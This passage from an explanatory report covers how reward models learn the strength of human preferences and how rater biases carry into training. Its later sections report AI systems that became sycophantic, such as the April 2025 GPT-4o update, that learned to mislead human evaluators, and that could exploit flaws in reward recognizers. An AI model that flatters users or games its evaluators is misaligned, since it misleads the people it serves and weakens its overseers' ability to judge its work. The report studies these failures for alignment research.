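Many projects already collect a rougher measure of strength by asking whether an answer is slightly or significantly better. Afsharrad and colleagues describe two common ways of training on these grades. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap between the two answers' values before calculating the Bradley–Terry penalty. In one version, the margin was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The HelpSteer2 team instead multiplied the penalty by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the grade.

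Suppose the preferred answer's value is 1 higher than the other's and a labeller has called it significantly better. The ordinary penalty is 0.31. Subtracting a margin of 3 from the gap raises the penalty to 2.13 and pushes the model to make the gap much wider, with the margin setting roughly how wide. Multiplying the penalty by 3 instead raises it to 0.94, which has the same effect as counting the comparison three times. This gives the pair more weight without specifying how large the gap should be.

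Both methods use numbers that a developer has to choose. Afsharrad and colleagues' own method instead learns the boundaries between grades from data. The table shows average RewardBench scores for three language models they trained on HelpSteer2 grades.

| Starting model | Margins | Multipliers | Learned boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 84.3% |
| Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
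| Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 76.8% |

No method was consistently best. These scores don't show how much the grades helped, because the comparison leaves out models trained only on which answer won. The researchers included such models only when they tested learned boundaries on the Llama model, as described earlier.

A model that chooses the right answer also doesn't necessarily know how strongly people prefer it. On new pairs, the model that learned boundaries during training predicted people's grades to within one grade 73% of the time. The Llama model trained with margins did so 49% of the time and the one trained with multipliers 37%, even after the researchers fitted boundaries to their values.

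### Agreement and response times

Developers can also infer strength from information they collect for other reasons. ResponseRank sorts comparisons from strongest to weakest, using a signal such as how many annotators agreed or how quickly someone answered. It then trains a reward model to leave a larger gap between the rewards of the two responses when the comparison is stronger. Because people work at different speeds, it can rank each annotator's comparisons separately. The method uses only this order, so developers don't have to decide, for example, how many seconds correspond to a given gap.

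Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of chatbot answers. Training a reward model with agreement among the annotators raised its score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Using each annotator's own rating of a preference as slight or clear raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance, and using response times didn't help.

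Agreement may have worked partly because it identifies labels that are likely to be correct. Some of the gain would then come from relying less on wrong labels, which doesn't require learning strength of preference. Measuring agreement also costs more than it appears to, since a developer has to pay several people to judge each pair.

Response times would be much cheaper, and psychologists have a detailed theory of why they should reveal strength. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers evidence until it favours one option strongly enough to decide. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in value, v, but also varies at random. If the person decides once the evidence reaches +1 or −1, then

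chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

average time = tanh(v) / v

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference doubled.

| Difference in value (v) | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

Choices are almost the same for a difference of 3 as for a difference of 5, but the average response time is 40% shorter for 5. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) turns this into a training method. If choosing the first option counts as +1 and the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average response time equals v. The paper proves that when an item's value is a weighted sum of its features, the error in estimates based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the values.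 The error grows much more slowly when the estimates also use response times.

Response times can also help when people disagree. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah et al., 2026) proves that response times can reveal the average strength of preference in a population, even if every person is anonymous and makes only one choice. In the earlier example with k = 10, the minority that cared strongly about answer A would decide between four and five times as fast as the majority. The votes would be tied, but a developer who also had the response times could tell that the votes for A reflected stronger preferences.

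To estimate the average, Echenique and colleagues multiply each choice (+1 or −1) by a weight that depends on how long the choice took, then average the results. The weights also depend on how much evidence people need before they decide, which the method estimates from the fastest responses. On simulated data and on real choices between rewards at different times, the method did about as well as one that was given this amount in advance. Estimates based only on choices had a systematic error that more data did not remove.

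The theory depends on assumptions that are hard to meet when people compare long answers. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone needs the same amount of evidence to decide, so a cautious person with a strong preference could look like someone who barely cares. Response times also include reading time, which can depend on the text, as Sawarni and colleagues note. In MultiPref, annotators also had to rate separate qualities and explain their choices, which Kaufmann and colleagues suspect obscured any link between response time and strength of preference. When they simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match ordinary training. A dataset in which people only read two answers and click on one would be a fairer test of real response times.

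### How many strength judgments are enough

A developer may not need to measure the strength of every preference. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting theory result showing that a few strength judgments, combined with complete rankings, can keep distortion below a fixed limit however many candidates there are. The number of judgments needed from each voter grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 only quadruples it. Without any strength judgments, the same increase would make the worst-case distortion about ten times as large.

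These judgments can be simple. Zhao and colleagues suggest that overseers could flag especially poor responses or say how strong a particular preference is. In their three-question example, flagging the direct answer that fails on the hard question would supply the information missing from the comparisons. They also suggest telling annotators to call two responses equal unless one is significantly better. The direct and careful answers would then tie on the easy questions, and the careful answer would win on the hard one. But this instruction works only for tasks where small differences don't matter, because it discards every small improvement.

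## When the part that is kept is itself biased

Telling annotators to call close answers equal has another benefit, because a bias is most likely to reverse close comparisons. Suppose the first ibuprofen answer is truly better by d points, but the second sounds more confident and physicians in general give it b extra points for that. Leaving random error aside, every physician sees a gap of

d − b

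and picks the first answer only if d is greater than b. With a bias of one point, physicians pick the right answer when the true gap is two points and the wrong one when it is half a point. Keeping only the winner therefore protects large differences from the bias and exposes small ones. Scores would misstate the gap by a point in both cases. If annotators declare a tie whenever the gap they see is below some threshold, a bias smaller than the threshold can hide a real difference but can't make the worse answer win.

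This protection disappears if a learner uses votes to estimate the size of a gap. Suppose each judged gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as in the earlier example. If the true gap is two points, the bias lowers the share of physicians who prefer the first answer from 92% to 76%. Thurstone's formula converts 76% into a gap of one point, which is d − b again. The winner is still right, but the values that a reward model learns contain the whole bias.

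### What more raters do

A majority vote is more reliable than a single rater only if each rater is right more than half the time. When independent raters are each right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. When each is right only 40% of the time, those majorities are right 25% and 2% of the time.

A small bias can make raters wrong more often than right. With the same random error of 1.4 points, raters pick the better answer 60% of the time when the true gap is 0.36 points. A bias of 0.72 points towards the worse answer lowers this to 40%. Agreement rates would not reveal the change, because two independent raters agree on 52% of such pairs in either case.

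Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), suggest that working conditions could produce a bias of this kind. Annotators under prolonged stress might start to reward different answers, and colleagues in the same conditions might shift in the same direction. The paper presents this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements. It also notes that shared conditions can make raters' errors correlated, which leaves fewer independent judgments to average. If the errors of any two raters had a correlation of 0.1, averaging 101 scores would be only as precise as averaging about nine independent ones.

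### Why training makes a bias worse

Training rewards whatever raises the score, whether that is quality or bias. Suppose the quality of a system's possible answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the bias in their scores has a standard deviation of half a point. If the two are unrelated and follow bell curves, bias accounts on average for 20% of a high-scoring answer's advantage. Once training has made nearly all the answers good, the standard deviation of their quality might fall to a quarter of a point. If the bias still varied as much as before, it would then account for 80% of the advantage, and it would more often determine which of two answers scores higher.

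Training can also produce answers whose scores are more biased than any the raters gave. Suppose raters add half a point for each doubling of an answer's length, and the answers they compared never differed in length by more than a factor of two, so the bias in each comparison was at most half a point. If the reward model extends the same pattern, a system that makes its answers eight times as long gains 1.5 points, enough to outweigh a one-point loss in quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which a system trained on upvotes from a question-and-answer website wrote long answers of lower quality.

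The votes don't contain the information needed to correct this bias. One rater may prefer a longer answer because it includes a necessary warning, and another because it looks thorough. Both votes produce the same record, so the reward model has to infer the reason from what the winning answers have in common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training strengthens sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by

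e^(strength × reward)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a system agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one more point of reward than every correction. At a strength of 1, agreement rises to 40%, and at a strength of 3 it rises to 83%. If corrections earned the extra point instead, agreement would fall to about 1% at a strength of 3. The starting point matters too, because a system that agreed only 0.1% of the time would reach just 2%.

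Weak training moves a model towards agreement or correction, depending on which has the higher average reward. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the votes, this depends on the average log odds that raters prefer agreement, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If 55% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs but only 5% do in a tenth, the average favours correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and the researchers scored these with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of several answers. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy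 on questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

### What raters reward

Wen and colleagues measured how training a system for approval affects people's judgments. They tested systems on answering questions about long passages and on writing programs. For the questions, they trained one system with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar answers. For programming, they imitated human checking with a program that ran only the two simplest tests. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

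| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Asking them how confident they were would not have solved the problem, since they were often confident when they approved wrong outputs from the trained systems. The systems were small by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, so the figures don't carry over directly to other projects. But the correct answers came from people without time limits, and Wen and colleagues note that such checks cost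 too much for large-scale training.

People can also give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people imagined themselves in a conflict they read about. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In each experiment, a randomly chosen group received answers that took the user's side.

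Both groups rated these answers about 9% higher in quality than the alternative and trusted the chatbot more. They also became more convinced that they were in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and one point in the real ones. Their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 1.45 points in the imagined conflicts and 0.49 points in the real ones, though nobody checked whether people later apologized. Still, the answers that people rated higher did worse on the outcome that Cheng and colleagues cared about.

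*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises a similar concern about oversight itself. It cites evidence that people prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs even when these make them less sceptical. Users may therefore not give low ratings to outputs that make them less watchful, though in principle they could.

The preference for agreement varies in strength. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI model to grade how much each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user. They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

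| Comparisons | Anthropic-HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims by the user | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user is right and agreement is appropriate. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's annotators, from five countries, slightly favoured disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions matter, because people may pick what they like in an open vote and judge more carefully when a project asks about values. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the content.

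### How much of sycophancy comes from preferences

Biased preferences are probably not the main source of sycophancy in many systems. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three families of open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In a test of flattering personal advice, most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, when scores went from 41–53% to 75–84%.

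Different kinds of sycophancy may start at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 model versions from five families. Even models with no fine-tuning shifted towards a wrong answer when the question included someone's claim that it was right, and they shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept their answer when a user later objected without giving a reason. All the models with further training gave way more often. Yang and colleagues found that models with no fine-tuning also gave way often, perhaps because their test used increasingly forceful rebuttals.

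These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' account, in which training increases sycophancy on some questions and reduces it on others. A small average change could hide larger changes in both directions. Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play down those values. The researchers had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

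### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of biased approval in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

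OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the clicks. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

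OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found, under other conditions, that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results from users. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

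The trial with users could not independently check the clicks. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the product. A model that learned to please users would do well on all of these measures, whether or not its answers were good for the users. The expert testers instead judged whether the model behaved as its designers intended.

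OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release checks and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its trials and automated tests, and let some users volunteer to test models earlier.

### Errors that reviewers share

Experts reviewing complex work can have the same problem as users giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a plan in which AI systems do much of the research needed to decide whether their successors are safe. People would review the results, and training would favour work that reviewers approve, so the remaining errors would tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Current systems' errors are often still easy to catch, so this is mainly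 a prediction about harder work and more capable systems.

Combining many results can then create false confidence. In the paper's example, AI systems produce ten studies that each suggest the next system is safe, but all ten rely on the same assumption. Suppose the chances of safety were even beforehand, and each result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it isn't. Ten independent results would raise the probability of safety to 99.998%. If the studies are right or wrong together, they count as only one result and raise it to 75%. Reviewers who share a bias could approve every study without noticing the assumption.

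A second kind of judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI system's plan was dangerous or its statement deceptive. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all questions, the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong. People's errors correlated less with an AI model's errors (0.41) than two AI models' errors did with each other (0.60), so people were the more useful check.

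With AI help, people's errors became more like the model's. When Sonnet suggested possible answers, people's accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With a different kind of help from Gemini, accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, because people did better on questions that the models got right. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't show that the help caused these changes. They also tried choosing automatically between the human and AI answers, but on average this did slightly worse than relying on the better of the two.

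### Finding a bias with reasons, corrections and spot checks

Designs that keep only a ranking or an approval often discard the reasons, corrections and comments that could reveal a bias. Comparisons alone can still show where feedback is inconsistent. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes a reward model that can do this by giving each answer a range of possible values instead of a single number. But a bias that all raters share produces consistent feedback, so finding it requires information beyond the comparisons.

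A small number of reliable answers can be enough to show whether raters are right more than half the time. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether raters are right 60% or 40% of the time on a certain kind of question. Reliable answers to about 65 comparisons would settle this with a 5% risk of error. Millions more votes from the raters would not settle it, unless the developer already knew which way the raters leaned. However, the developer has to check each kind of question separately. Twenty kinds would require about 1,300 reliable answers, and a bias on a kind that nobody checked would remain hidden.

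Reasons and corrections are less dependable. A rater who favours confident answers may sincerely describe them as more accurate. Corrections can also be poor, as those from the HelpSteer3 editors and the robot operators often were. Written explanations didn't improve the HelpSteer2 reward model, but a developer who read a sample of them might still notice a bias.

Spot checks can fail too. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong but didn't identify the problem, and a vague warning is easy to overrule when the figures look good. Voudouris and colleagues list limited attention and limited expertise among the main bottlenecks in human supervision, and these limits apply to reviewers as well as raters. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recommends selecting and training reviewers carefully and having them challenge one another's work, but predicts that this won't be enough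 for the hardest judgments.

Storing the questions and answers takes less work than asking every rater for reasons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed only the stored text and the recorded choices to find where people favoured agreement. Their AI grader matched people's verdicts on about 92% of 398 test examples, so a developer could use a similar grader for a first search and have experts check only the comparisons it flags. Once a developer has found this bias, Shapira and colleagues show how to subtract a penalty from the reward so that training doesn't increase the bias. The penalty requires a reliable way to recognize both agreement and false beliefs, and a system can learn to exploit the recognizer's mistakes.
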